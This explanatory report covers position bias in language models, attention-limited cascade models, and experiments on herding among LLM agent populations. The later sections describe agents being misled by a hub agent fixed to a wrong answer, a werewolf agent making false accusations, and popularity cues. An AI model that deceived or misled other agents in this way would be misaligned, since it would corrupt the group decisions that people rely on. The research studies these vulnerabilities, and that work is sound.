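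A token in a language model can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, a restriction called causal masking. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) shows how this favours the beginning of the input. A simplified version of the paper's calculation has five tokens and two layers, and each token spreads its weight evenly over the tokens it can draw on. After the first layer, the last token has taken a fifth of its content from each position. But the first token has also contributed to every other token, so in the second layer the last token picks up the first token's content from all five positions.

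Residual connections have the opposite effect and favour the most recent tokens, because they carry each token's own content forward alongside whatever attention adds. The second row of the table assumes that each layer keeps half of a token's own content.

| Share of the last token's content that comes from | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 46% | 26% | 16% | 9% | 4% |
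| Attention and residual connections | 21% | 16% | 14% | 12% | 36% |

The second row is high at both ends and low in between. Many models also encode token positions in a way that adds to the influence of recent tokens. Herasimchyk and colleagues compared their full theory with the measured influence of each position in trained models and found an average discrepancy of 0.09, compared with 0.62 for a theory that includes only attention. The theory describes average tendencies, which the content of a post can outweigh.

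### How large the effects are now

*Lost in the Middle*, a 2024 paper by Nelson Liu and colleagues, showed that moving the document containing the answer to the middle of the input could lower GPT-3.5's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

Newer models do much better on this test. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, gave models 20 documents, with the answer in the first, fifth, tenth, fifteenth or last. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 6.8 points for the small Qwen3-1.7B and 2.1 points for GPT-5.2. Most models still did best when the answer was at either end, and reasoning at length before answering made results more even across positions.

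The other 19 documents in that test were picked at random, so they were easy to tell from the right one. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used more confusing surroundings, placing a maths problem among other maths problems in inputs of up to 64,000 tokens. When the other problems came with solutions, Xiaomi's MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96 percent of the problems at the end of the input and 8 percent of those in the middle. When the surrounding text was unrelated prose, accuracy was no lower in the middle than at the end.

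At the longest setting, three of four newer models lost almost nothing among solved problems, but all four lost between 16 and 56 points among unsolved ones. Each figure rests on only 50 problems, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the unanswered questions may have interfered with the task. A feed similarly contains many posts in the same format that invite a response.

The middle isn't always the worst position. In *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual test, most models were best at filling in a missing sentence when it belonged in the middle of a document, apparently because they relied on superficial cues. *General Decision Models* (2026) is closer to an agent choosing an action, because its three models had to pick from a fixed set of options. All three used evidence in the middle least, at lengths of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, which is within the range of an ordinary feed. These results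 suggest that position effects in agents may differ from those in humans. A later section covers experiments that measured position effects in feeds.

Input length affects some tasks more than others. *ATLAS* (2026) tested 26 models on inputs of 8,000 to 1 million tokens. Most models' performance declined steadily up to 128,000 tokens and diverged sharply after that. In *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026), leading models such as GPT 5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 found facts in 512,000 tokens almost perfectly. They were much less reliable at working out the current state of something after many changes, and on some of these tasks they did no better than simple guessing strategies. An agent might therefore find the charger warning in an enormous feed but fail to work out from a long series of corrections which chargers are faulty. This mainly affects agents whose harness lets old messages accumulate.

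### What the model receives and what it uses

A model can fail to use a post in its input even when it can repeat the post. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted essays between the facts of a problem and the question about them. At 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B could recite the facts and the question exactly for 970 of 1,000 problems, but its accuracy in solving them fell by 24.2 percent.

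Du and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to length itself, partly because accuracy also fell when they hid the filler from the model and left only a gap in its place. Liu disputes this because, in Liu's recall test, hiding the filler lowered scores by up to 46 points and leaving it visible did not lower them, so hiding the filler seems to reduce accuracy by itself. This objection doesn't apply to the result with the essays, which the model could see.

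Instructions can also keep a model from using information in its context. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, wrote 64 radiology cases that each contained a lung nodule and a second, dangerous finding. Four models almost always reported the second finding when asked for all significant findings, but did so in only 8 to 53 percent of cases when asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule. An agent told to sort invoices might likewise overlook a warning about a charger.

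For any post that a followed account publishes, the chance of a response is therefore a product:

P(response) = P(the model receives the post) × P(response, given that it receives the post)

If 5 percent of agents forward the warning, the harness may have delivered it to 10 percent of them, half of whom forwarded it, or to all of them, with only 5 percent interested. The persuasion simulation logs every post that enters a feed and the route it took, so a researcher can separate the effect of delivery from that of interest. To find out why an agent ignored a post it received, a researcher can rerun the saved input with one thing changed, repeating each version because a model's answers vary.

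| Observation | Likely reason for the lack of response |
|---|---|
| The saved input doesn't contain the post | The harness dropped it |
| The agent responds if the post is in a different place | Position |
| The agent responds if the post is alone in the feed | Competition from other posts, or length |
| The agent mentions the post when asked for anything important, but not when doing its task | Its instructions |
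| The agent describes the post correctly but doesn't act on it under any instructions | A low tendency to act on such posts |

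## Mathematical models of cascades under finite attention

How far a post travels depends on more than the chance that one agent responds to it, because each reshare also pushes other posts out of readers' feeds. Physicists and computer scientists have modelled this competition by following many posts at once through a network of readers with limited feeds.

*Competition among memes in a world with limited attention* (Weng et al., 2012) simulates users with finite feeds and memories. *Information Cascades in Feed-based Networks of Users with Limited Attention* (Sreenivasan, Chan et al., 2015) summarises the model's central rule, under which a user whose turn comes up either writes a new post or forwards one picked at random from the feed. Although users have no preference for good posts, a few posts become extremely popular while most are soon forgotten.

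### Posts that overwrite one another

The model by Weng and colleagues has too many parameters to solve easily on paper. In *Competition-induced criticality in a model of meme popularity*, Gleeson, Ward and colleagues (2013) simplified it into one they could solve. In their version, each user has a screen that holds a single post. At every step, a randomly chosen user either writes a new post, with a small probability μ, or reshares the post on their screen. Either way, the post replaces whatever was on their followers' screens.

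Suppose everyone follows z accounts and has z followers. A post stays on a screen until one of the z followed accounts takes a turn and overwrites it, so the average user gets only 1/z of a turn in that time. But each turn puts z new copies on other screens. On average, then, each copy produces z × 1/z = 1 new copy before it disappears. (New posts lower this slightly, to 0.98 for z = 10 and μ = 0.02.)

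The branching number is the average number of new copies that each copy produces. If it is below 1, cascades die out, and if it is above 1, some of them grow until they run out of people. At exactly 1, the critical point, cascades of every size occur, and the chance that a post is shared n times falls as n^(−3/2). A post is therefore about 32 times less likely to be shared 1,000 times than 100 times. Gleeson and colleagues point out that the exponents for retweeted links, hashtags and video views are also usually close to 1.5. Models in which items attract attention in proportion to their existing popularity give exponents of 2 or more.

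In the model of Gleeson and colleagues, competition for screens brings the branching number to 1 whatever the posts are about, which may explain why almost every story on Digg seemed close to the critical value of the independent cascade model. The result also holds if screens have room for several posts, if followers reject some of what they receive, or if nobody may share the same post twice. In *The origin of the criticality in meme popularity distribution on complex networks*, Kim, Park and Yook (2016) trace the power law to a balance between the creation of new posts and the extinction of old ones. They find that this balance holds while the rate of new posts is fairly low.

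With μ = 0.02, one share in 50 is a new post, so the average post gets 50 shares, counting the first. Most posts get far fewer. In *Effects of Network Structure, Competition and Memory Time on Social Spreading Phenomena* (2016), Gleeson, O'Sullivan and colleagues calculate that 37 percent of posts are never reshared if users have similar numbers of followers (11 on average), and 50 percent if a few users have very many followers.

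The 2016 paper also replaces the single screen with a stream of past posts, which users search backwards for something to reshare. Gleeson and colleagues fitted this version to a year of data on about 140,000 hashtags connected with a Spanish protest movement. It reproduced how popularity was distributed across hashtags and how average popularity grew over time, but the basic version gave the wrong share of hashtags that nobody reused. Because the researchers could adjust several parameters, the successful matches are only moderately strong evidence for the mechanism.

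These models show that popularity can be very unequal without any difference in quality, but not that real posts are equally good. The assumption of equal appeal seems especially doubtful for AI agents that run on the same language model, because a post that suits that model will have an advantage with every agent that receives it. Luck might then matter less than it does among people with varied tastes.

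### Feeds with room for more than one reshare

In the models so far, a user shares one post per turn, so resharing one post means not resharing another. Sreenivasan and colleagues removed this restriction. When a user becomes active, they write a new post with probability pₙ and then go through the whole feed of up to L posts, newest first, forwarding each with probability pᵣ. New arrivals push the oldest posts out of the feed.

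A post may still be in the feed on the user's next visit, which gives it another chance. If ρₙ is the probability that it lasts for exactly n visits, the overall chance that the user forwards it is

Σ ρₙ · [1 − (1 − pᵣ)^n]

With pᵣ = 0.1, a post that stays in the feed for one visit has a 10 percent chance, and a post that stays for five has a 41 percent chance. A longer feed therefore helps a post by keeping it available for more visits.

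Sreenivasan and colleagues ran the model on networks of 10,000 users in which a few users had very many contacts. At pᵣ = 0.02, cascades stayed small. At pᵣ = 0.98, posts regularly reached much of the network in the simulations whose cascade sizes they plotted. The threshold between the two regimes falls as the feed gets longer. When the feed held only two posts, the branching number stayed below 1 at every value of pᵣ, so even users who forwarded nearly everything they saw could not keep a cascade going. More forwarding also pushes posts out of feeds faster.

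Sustained growth is possible in this model but not in that of Gleeson and colleagues, probably because the models differ in how many posts a user may share per turn. Harnesses also differ in this respect. In the forum simulation described earlier, an agent's turn ends with its first post or comment, which resembles the model of Gleeson and colleagues. In the persuasion simulation, an agent can react to everything in its feed, so large cascades should be easier to start there, even with the same language model and posts.

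The model of Sreenivasan and colleagues fits agents better than people in one respect, because its feed has a hard limit of L posts, much as a harness might pass an agent only ten. It gives every post within that limit the same chance, so it leaves out any effect of a post's position on the language model.

The comparison with real data is weak. Sreenivasan and colleagues collected about 3 million tweets around the 2014 Super Bowl and estimated branching numbers for four hashtags, which ranged from 1.1 for #bestbuds to 12.1 for #GoHawks. The order of the estimates matched the order of the cascade sizes. But all four estimates were above 1, including those for hashtags whose cascades looked subcritical or critical. They didn't have the follower network and inferred it from who mentioned whom, so the values themselves are probably unreliable.

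### Does quality still matter?

In the well-known paper *Limited individual attention and online virality of low-quality information* (2017), Qiu and colleagues gave each post a quality and had users prefer better ones. They concluded that under realistic conditions low-quality information was just as likely to go viral as high-quality information. The paper has since been retracted, so this finding should not count as evidence. According to an editor's note on a PBS NewsHour article, *Study retracted* (Akpan, 2017), the retraction was on 7 January 2019 and was due to a software bug and a discrepancy in the modelling. Indiana University's record of the paper has a weaker conclusion, that high-quality information has "little advantage".

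One of the paper's co-authors published a similar model later that year. In *Diffusion of Information in an Online Social Network with Limited Attention* (Oliveira and Chan, 2019), every post has a quality between 0 and 1, and users pick from the most recent posts in memory with probability proportional to quality. The link between quality and popularity weakened when memories were shorter or new posts more frequent. Oliveira and Chan cite the retracted paper without mentioning the retraction, and their model is too similar to that paper's to serve as an independent check.

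The effect of short memory follows from the selection rule. Suppose a post of quality 0.9 competes with posts of quality 0.5. If the user remembers only one post, they have no choice to make. With two posts in memory, the user picks the better one 64 percent of the time, 1.3 times as often as they would at random. With ten, they pick it 17 percent of the time, 1.7 times as often as at random. Readers need alternatives to favour good posts. For an AI agent, a longer feed would bring this benefit only if the language model can identify good posts and doesn't become less accurate as the input grows.

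### Why dividing attention stops hubs from amplifying

A hub is a member of a network with far more contacts than most. In models of disease, hubs drive epidemics because they are easy to infect and can infect many others. A short derivation shows why hubs lose this role if people with more contacts respond less to each one.

Take an undirected network whose links are random apart from the number of contacts, k, that each member has. Let pₖ be the fraction of members with k contacts, and let angle brackets denote averages over all members. A post that travels along a link is more likely to arrive at a well-connected member, because more links lead there. The probability that it arrives at a member with k contacts is k·pₖ/⟨k⟩. If that member reshares with probability r(k), the post goes on to k − 1 others. The mean number of new sharers per sharer is therefore

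R = Σ (k·pₖ/⟨k⟩) · r(k) · (k − 1)

If everyone responds with the same chance λ, this becomes

R = λ(⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩)/⟨k⟩

The average of k² is dominated by the hubs, so a few of them can raise R above 1. If the chance is instead c/k, the k in the denominator cancels the k that made hubs easy to reach:

R = c(1 − 1/⟨k⟩)

Now only the average number of contacts matters, and R can never exceed c, however large the hubs are.

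In a hypothetical network, 90 percent of members have 5 contacts and 10 percent have 55, so ⟨k⟩ = 10 and ⟨k²⟩ = 325. Setting λ = 0.05 and c = 0.5 makes both rules give a member with 10 contacts a 5 percent chance of responding.

| | Members with 5 contacts | Members with 55 contacts | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of arrivals | 45% | 55% | |
| Contribution to R if everyone's chance is 5% | 0.09 | 1.49 | 1.58 |
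| Contribution to R if the chance is 0.5/k | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.45 |

With equal response, each sharer leads to an average of 1.58 new sharers, so the cascade can grow. With divided attention, the average is 0.45 and the cascade dies out. On average, people reshare 5 percent of arrivals under both rules. The outcomes differ because hubs make up 55 percent of sharers with equal response but 10 percent with divided attention.

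Hodas and Lerman fitted a response to Twitter users that falls slightly more slowly than 1/k. Applying that decline to the example gives R = 0.54, so the cascade still dies out. The calculation assumes that each member receives the post only once. In a real network, where people's contacts overlap, repeated exposures would change the figures.

In 2016, Gleeson and colleagues reached a matching result for directed networks such as Twitter, where a user's number of followers can differ from the number of accounts they follow. In their model, if new posts are rare, a post's time at the top of a user's stream is inversely proportional to the number of accounts the user follows. Averaged over all users, the branching number is 1 for any distribution of followers.

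Hubs keep their advantage as sources, though. In the example with divided attention, a cascade that starts at a hub reaches 6 sharers on average, including the first, compared with 1.5 for one that starts at a member with 5 contacts. In Gleeson and colleagues' formula, expected popularity also rises linearly with the number of followers of the person who posts first. With z = 10, μ = 0.02 and followers who consider everything they receive, a post gets about 50 shares if its author has 10 followers and about 4,900 if its author has 1,000.

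An AI agent's harness alone can divide attention this way. Suppose that each contact in the example has one post to offer and that the harness picks at most ten of these posts at random. Members with 5 contacts receive every post offered to them, while hubs receive 18 percent. For a cascade to grow, agents would have to reshare about 14 percent of the posts they receive, compared with 3 percent if there were no limit. Researchers can use simulated networks to measure separately whether the model itself responds less when an agent has more contacts.

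### A model written for LLM agents

All these models allocate feed space without regard to who wrote a post, apart from how often each person posts. A harness could instead reserve the space for prominent sources, and scarce attention would then make hubs more powerful as sources. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) analyses this situation. It studies what a group of agents comes to believe rather than how far a post travels. The agents exchange messages over several rounds, and each declares a belief.

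Liu and colleagues separate exposure from realised influence. Exposure, in their sense, covers every message that the network makes available to an agent, whether or not the harness passes it on. Realised influence is the weight that a source actually has in the agent's next belief. To calculate it, they multiply agent i's exposure to source j by the source's social power, a measure of how central it is in the network. This gives a score sᵢⱼ, which they turn into an influence weight:

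Cᵢⱼ = sᵢⱼ^(1/β) / Σₖ sᵢₖ^(1/β)

The parameter β is the attention width. If an agent has three sources with scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the weights are as follows.

| Attention width | First source | Second source | Third source |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.1 (narrow) | 99.4% | 0.6% | under 0.1% |
| β = 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| β = 10 (wide) | 35% | 33% | 32% |

Liu and colleagues measure how much independent information survives by the effective sample size. If the group's final estimate gives agent i's initial belief the weight qᵢ, and the weights add up to 1, then

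N_eff = 1 / Σ qᵢ²

A hundred agents with equal weights have an effective sample size of 100. If one agent has half the total weight and the others share the rest equally, the effective sample size drops to about 4, so the group's estimate is about as precise as the average of four independent opinions.

The theory then assumes a simple rule for how beliefs change:

bᵢ(t+1) = (1 − a)·bᵢ(0) + a·Σⱼ Cᵢⱼ·bⱼ(t)

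Each agent mixes its initial belief with the weighted beliefs of others, where *a* is the weight on others' beliefs. Liu and colleagues prove two results about this rule when agents talk for a long time and give almost no weight to their initial beliefs.

1. Narrow attention leads to what they call herding. Suppose that the same hub is the top source for every other agent, that the hub has one top source of its own, that there are no ties, and that influence can pass from any agent to any other. Then for small enough β, the effective sample size is at most 8, no matter how many agents there are. As β approaches 0, it approaches 2, because everyone copies the hub and the hub copies one other agent.
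2. Wide attention recovers much of the information if exposure runs both ways along every link and the network is connected. The effective sample size approaches n⟨k⟩²/⟨k²⟩, where n is the number of agents. It equals n only if all agents have the same number of contacts. In the network with 5 and 55 contacts, 1,000 agents would be worth about 308.

Even unlimited attention therefore doesn't make a network with hubs fully wise, since agents with more contacts are heard more often.

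Liu and colleagues propose an equalising rule to correct this. Each source has a divisor, which starts at 1, and the harness divides the source's weight by it for every reader. After each round, the harness multiplies the divisor by the total attention the source received. A hub that received the equivalent of 20 readers' full attention in the first round has its weight divided by 20 in the second, before the weights are rescaled. When every source receives the same total attention, all initial beliefs count equally in the rule above and the effective sample size is n, provided a is below 1 and who reads whom doesn't depend on what they believe. One update per round only approximates equal totals.

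Equal weights are best when all agents are equally reliable. But if the hub is the only agent that has inspected the faulty charger, reducing its influence gives less weight to the best evidence in the network. Liu and colleagues give a version of the rule for sources of unequal reliability, but using it requires knowing how reliable each source is.

### How well the theory describes real agents

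Language models don't have to follow the assumed rule, so Liu and colleagues also prove a bound on how far they can drift from it. If an agent's declared belief never differs from the rule's prediction by more than δ in a single round, the total gap never exceeds δ/(1 − a), where a is the largest value among the agents. The bound is about 1.3δ when a = 0.25 and 100δ when a = 0.99, and there is no fixed bound when a = 1. The results on narrow and wide attention concern the limit as a approaches 1, where this bound constrains real agents least.

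The measured gap stayed within the bound in all 254 runs that Liu and colleagues checked, but this was mathematically guaranteed because they set δ to the largest one-round difference in the same run. Their more informative result is that the rule's weighted average of initial beliefs accounted for 74 percent of the variation in the agents' collective estimates, compared with 28 percent for a plain average.

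The main experiments use puzzles in which each agent has a different clue and the group must combine them. Most agents run on Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small model. Liu and colleagues place one agent at the hub, fix its answer to a wrong option and make it ignore the other agents. In these discussions a = 1, so the bound doesn't apply. The share of correct group answers with eight agents on the HiddenBench puzzles was as follows.

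| Hub | Allocation of influence | β = 0.1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed to a wrong answer | Standard | 8% | 73% |
| Fixed to a wrong answer | Equalised | 67% | 60% |
| Free to answer | Standard | 58% | 72% |
| Free to answer | Equalised | 68% | 77% |

Narrow attention lowered accuracy by 65 percentage points with the stubborn hub and by 13 points without it. The collapse therefore depends mostly on placing a persistently wrong source where every agent reads it. The collapse was just as severe with 24 agents (5 percent correct with narrow attention and 77 percent with wide attention).

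In the party game Werewolf, the villagers try to identify the player who is secretly the werewolf. In this version, the werewolf sits at the hub and accuses somebody else. With 16 players, the villagers found the werewolf 59 percent of the time at wide width and never at narrow width. When the werewolf made no false accusation, they still succeeded only 16 percent of the time at narrow width, so most of the loss in this larger game seems to come from missing clues rather than deference to the hub. The equalising rule raised the success rate only to 24 percent, even when Liu and colleagues ran it to completion in every round.

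The effect also depends on the task. In a debate where every agent could answer the question alone, widening attention improved accuracy by only 7 points. In a fishing game with no private clues to combine, every group kept its fish stock going for the full 12 months, regardless of attention width.

### Who narrows the attention?

Liu and colleagues assume that an LLM agent absorbs only some of the messages available to it and gives most weight to the sources that stand out. Their experiments impose this selectivity rather than measure it. The language model never receives β. The harness calculates the influence weights and passes on only the messages from the highest-weighted sources, adding sources in order until their weights reach 0.9 of the total. In the example with three sources, an agent with β = 0.1 would receive one message, and an agent with β = 1 or β = 10 would receive all three.

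The ranking also comes from the experimental setup, not the model. In the experiments with a central hub, Liu and colleagues set each agent's exposure to the hub at 1 and to every other agent at 0.15. At β = 0.1, the formula raises scores to the tenth power, which makes the hub's score more than 100 million times that of any other source.

In one puzzle, a team has to choose a refuge after a chemical spill. A washed-out road has cut off the official safe site, Maple Lodge, but only one agent knows this. When β was 0.1, another agent, which had no clue of its own, received only the hub's message, which warned that a different site lay in the path of the chemical cloud. The agent chose Maple Lodge, which was reasonable given what it had been shown. When β was 10, it also received the messages about the road and about working radio equipment at a third site, and it correctly chose the third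 site.

The model's capacity did not require the limit either. Messages in these discussions were at most 320 tokens long, so 23 of them come to at most about 7,400 tokens, and Liu and colleagues set the context window to 16,000 tokens or more for large groups whose messages needed the space.

The runs at β = 10 come closer to testing the premise, because the harness then passed on nearly every message. Groups with the stubborn hub did about as well as groups without it (73 and 72 percent), even though the prompt labelled each message with its weight and put the hub's message first. If the Qwen model naturally concentrated on the most prominent source, the hub should still have made groups do worse.

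Without a stubborn hub, groups of Llama-3.1-8B agents did worse when they received more messages, getting 55 percent of the puzzles right at β = 0.1 and only 33 percent at β = 10. Liu and colleagues attribute this to weaker reasoning. The model may also be dividing its attention, so that each message has less effect as others arrive. A researcher could distinguish these explanations by giving an agent every message, unweighted and in random order, then changing one message at a time and recording how much the answer changes as the number of messages grows.

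## Experiments on visible popularity, with people and with agents

Votes on Digg reflected both the displayed counts and the appeal of the stories. An experiment can separate the two by offering the same items to several groups, showing counts to some and hiding them from others, and letting each group's counts build up separately. Sociologists ran such an experiment with people in 2004 and 2005, and two studies in autumn 2026 adapted it for AI agents.

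### Music Lab

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 visitors to the Music Lab website. Visitors chose songs to play from a menu of bands and songs, and could download a song after playing it. A fifth of the visitors saw nothing about other people's choices. The site assigned the rest at random to eight "worlds" of about 700 people each. Every song started with zero downloads in every world, and visitors saw only their own world's download counts.

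The study consisted of two experiments that differed in how the songs were laid out. In the first, the songs appeared in a three-column grid, in a random order for each visitor, with the download counts beside them. In the second, they appeared in a single column with the most downloaded song at the top. Visitors who were not shown the counts saw the same layouts in random order, and their downloads are the independent baseline, a measure of how much this population liked each song.

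Salganik and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all songs have the same number of downloads and approaches 1 when one song has them all. Inequality was higher in all 16 worlds with counts than in the groups without them, and highest with the sorted list. They measured unpredictability as the average difference between two worlds in a song's share of all downloads. Unpredictability was also higher with counts, and highest with the sorted list. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

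Visitors played fewer than four songs on average, and the median visitor played one. People in the first experiment downloaded 30 percent of the songs they played when they saw counts and 29 percent when they didn't. In the second experiment, the figures were 40 and 39 percent. These averages suggest that the counts mainly changed which songs people played, and therefore that popularity worked largely through discovery, the step that limited-attention models emphasise. However, the averages could also be this close if the counts raised the download rate for popular songs and lowered it for the others.

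### False counts and recovery

A song may be popular because it is good, so Salganik and Watts (2008) also tested false popularity in *Leading the Herd Astray*, which used a new music market with 12,207 participants. In two of its worlds, they let download counts build up for a start-up period and then inverted them for everyone who came later. The most popular song swapped counts and list positions with the least popular, the second most popular with the 47th, and so on. For most songs, the false popularity became at least partly real, but the best songs eventually recovered.

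Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, argues that the better option usually recovers. An inferior option can keep its lead only if people choose it at least as often as its share of earlier choices. Suppose 15 percent of people would choose option A without any information, but by chance 95 percent of the early choosers picked it. If the next people give equal weight to their own taste and to the count, 55 percent of them choose A. That is still a majority, but it is well below 95 percent, so A's share falls. Later people then see a weaker signal, and A eventually loses its lead.

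The speed of recovery depends heavily on w, the weight that people give to popularity, which is 0.5 in the example. The expected gap between A's share and the 15 percent it would get without influence shrinks in proportion to n^−(1−w), where n is the number of people who have chosen. The gap eventually closes for any w below 1.

| Weight on popularity (w) | Part of the gap after 30 choices that remains after 720 |
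|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 73% |
| 0.99 | 97% |

With a weight of 0.99, a population would look permanently stuck in an experiment the size of Music Lab.

Human populations generally did not get stuck with their early rankings. Van de Rijt split the downloads in each of the 16 original worlds into an earlier and a later half and compared the song ranking in each half with the baseline ranking. The later half was closer to the baseline in 15 of the 16 worlds. With the unsorted grid, the average rank correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.78, almost as high as in a random sample of downloads by people who saw no counts (0.79). With the sorted list, it rose from 0.57 to 0.66, leaving a larger gap to the corresponding figure of 0.75. In the one exception, a song that did poorly elsewhere stayed ahead of the song that was the favourite in all seven other worlds.

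Van de Rijt also reanalysed the inverted counts. The inversion put the worse song ahead in 20 of the 24 swapped pairs, and its advantage then shrank in every one of them. Among the later participants in both worlds, the song that had been first before the inversion was again ahead of the song that had been last, by 75 downloads to 74 in one world and 99 to 58 in the other, even though it had been moved to the bottom of the list, where people had to scroll to see it. Van de Rijt's own experiment ran for longer and used seven choices between pairs of items such as pictures or song fragments. The option that people preferred when choosing independently won every time.

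Counts may even help people find good songs. Van de Rijt suggests that the first visitors to Music Lab, with 48 unknown songs to choose from, missed many of the best ones. Later visitors could use the counts to decide what to play, which led them to better songs on average.

In other experiments, arbitrary head starts had modest effects on people. In one study that van de Rijt reanalysed, the chance of signing a petition was 67 percent when it showed more than a million signatures and 62 percent when it showed fewer than 100. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, found a larger effect on a social news site, where a positive prior rating raised the likelihood of further positive ratings by 32 percent and final ratings by 25 percent on average. Users corrected false negative ratings. Popularity may also change what people are willing to try. Arvidsson, Hedström and Keuschnigg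 (2025), in *Wide Social Influence and the Emergence of the Unexpected*, used Spotify data to identify a kind of influence that widens the range of music people listen to, which makes collective outcomes diverge from initial tastes.

### Music Lab with 168,480 agents

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, recreated the experiment with 13 language models. They generated 48 new songs so that the songs were unlikely to be in any model's training data, and gave the agents only the titles and lyrics. Each agent had a persona with an age, gender, country and two favourite music genres.

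Each agent saw all 48 titles and had to pick exactly four. It then read the lyrics of those four songs and decided whether to recommend each one. Every recommendation raised the song's count by one before the next agent's turn. In the conditions with counts, agents saw the counts both when they picked titles and when they judged the lyrics. All agents in a population ran on the same model, and each acted once.

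| Condition | Counts | Order of titles | Worlds per model | Agents per world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Hidden | Random | 1 | 1,440 |
| Weak influence | Shown | Random | 8 | 720 |
| Strong influence | Shown | Most recommended first | 8 | 720 |

This makes 12,960 agents per model. The independent condition is especially important because the agents agreed with each other much more than people did, even without seeing any counts. The average Gini coefficient in that condition was 0.446 for the agents and 0.187 for the Music Lab visitors.

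Hashemi and colleagues measured how far counts moved a population from its own baseline with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ pᵢ · log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is song i's market share in a world with counts, and qᵢ is its share in the independent world. The divergence is 0 if the shares are identical. All 13 models diverged significantly from their baselines in both conditions. The average divergence was about nine times the human value with counts alone and about four times with popularity ordering.

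These multiples exaggerate the difference in behaviour, because divergence grows faster than the shift in shares. If two songs split the recommendations equally in the baseline, a shift to 60–40 gives a divergence of 0.02 (with natural logarithms). A shift to 80–20 is three times as large but gives a divergence of 0.19, more than nine times as high.

The ratios also imply that sorting the list by popularity affected people much more than agents. Sorting raised the agents' average divergence by about 65 percent, while human divergence must have almost quadrupled for the gap to narrow from nine times to four. Some of the human increase may come from the change of layout between the two Music Lab experiments, or from the different visitors they attracted (36 percent of participants were female in the first and 74 percent in the second).

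Parallel worlds of agents also produced very different hits. With 48 songs, the unpredictability measure times 24 is the fraction of one world's recommendations that would have to move to other songs to match another world. For the eight models that Hashemi and colleagues class as non-reasoning, meaning they answer without first working through the problem at length, this fraction was 70 percent with the sorted list and 7 percent without counts. Populations of these models were more than twice as unpredictable as people in both influence conditions. The five reasoning models were only modestly less predictable than people on average, and three of them (GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6) were slightly more predictable than people when the list was sorted.

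### What the first 30 agents decided

Hashemi and colleagues then asked whether a song's later popularity depended more on its appeal or on early luck. They correlated songs' market shares in the influence worlds with their shares in the independent world. They also compared the choices of the first 30 agents in each world with those of all later agents.

| Population | Correlation with the baseline, weak influence | Correlation with the baseline, strong influence | First 30 with later agents, weak influence | First 30 with later agents, strong influence |
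|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| Reasoning models (mean) | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Non-reasoning models (mean) | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.79 | 1.00 |

When the list was sorted, the first 30 agents running the small model Gemma 3 4B almost completely determined what the next 690 recommended, and the songs' appeal had little effect. GPT-5's early and later recommendations were also highly correlated, but its choices stayed close to its baseline, so the agents probably agreed largely because they would have chosen the same songs anyway.

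Human worlds moved back towards the baseline in 15 of 16 cases, but agent worlds showed no consistent correction. Some moved closer to the baseline in the second half and others moved away, and with strong influence the average change was near zero. Under the simple rule in the previous section, a very high weight on popularity would produce this pattern over 720 choices, so Hashemi and colleagues don't rule out correction over a longer run. A population whose early choices already matched its baseline would also show little change.

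The claim that agents herd more than people is well supported for non-reasoning models, but whether it holds for reasoning models depends on the measure. With the sorted list, the reasoning models diverged more than people on average but correlated better with their own baseline. Their Gini coefficient rose by 0.19, compared with 0.31 for people and 0.44 for the non-reasoning models.

### How fair the comparison with people is

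Unlike the Music Lab visitors, the agents read lyrics instead of listening to music and recommended songs instead of downloading them. They also saw the songs in a list, whereas people in the first Music Lab experiment saw a grid. An agent has nothing at stake when it decides whether to recommend a song, whereas a person who downloads one presumably wants to hear it again. Hashemi and colleagues treat the human figures as a qualitative benchmark and call for an experiment in which people do exactly the same task as the agents.

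A shopping experiment in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) comes closer to a matched comparison, because it gave agents and people the same kind of product choice. It added cues such as "This product is a best seller!" These and other persuasive cues shifted agents' choices by anywhere from a negligible amount to more than 50 percentage points. Such cues shifted people's choices by 9.9 points. The agents ran on models that are now old, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, but the result makes it less likely that the gap between agents and people in the song experiment comes only from the change of task.

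The fixed quota of four songs is another weakness. It matches the average number of songs that people played, but the median person played only one, and people could choose how many to play. A quota also forces agents to leave out songs they might have liked. When Hashemi and colleagues raised it to 12, average divergence with the sorted list fell from 1.19 to 0.75, with a drop in all 13 models, while unpredictability fell by only about a sixth. The small quota therefore explains over a third of the divergence in the main experiment but little of the difference between worlds. Lowering the non-reasoning models' sampling temperature from 1.0 to 0.7, which makes their answers less random, slightly increased their average divergence.

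Populations of a single model may also exaggerate herding. In van de Rijt's account, crowds correct themselves because enough people resist a misleading count, and their choices encourage others to do the same. Copies of one model may not resist in this way, even with different personas. Mixing several models might help if their preferences or responses to counts differ enough, but this experiment has no mixed populations. A company that runs many agents on one model is closer to this experiment than a public platform where people bring their own agents.

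### Agents did not simply pick from the top

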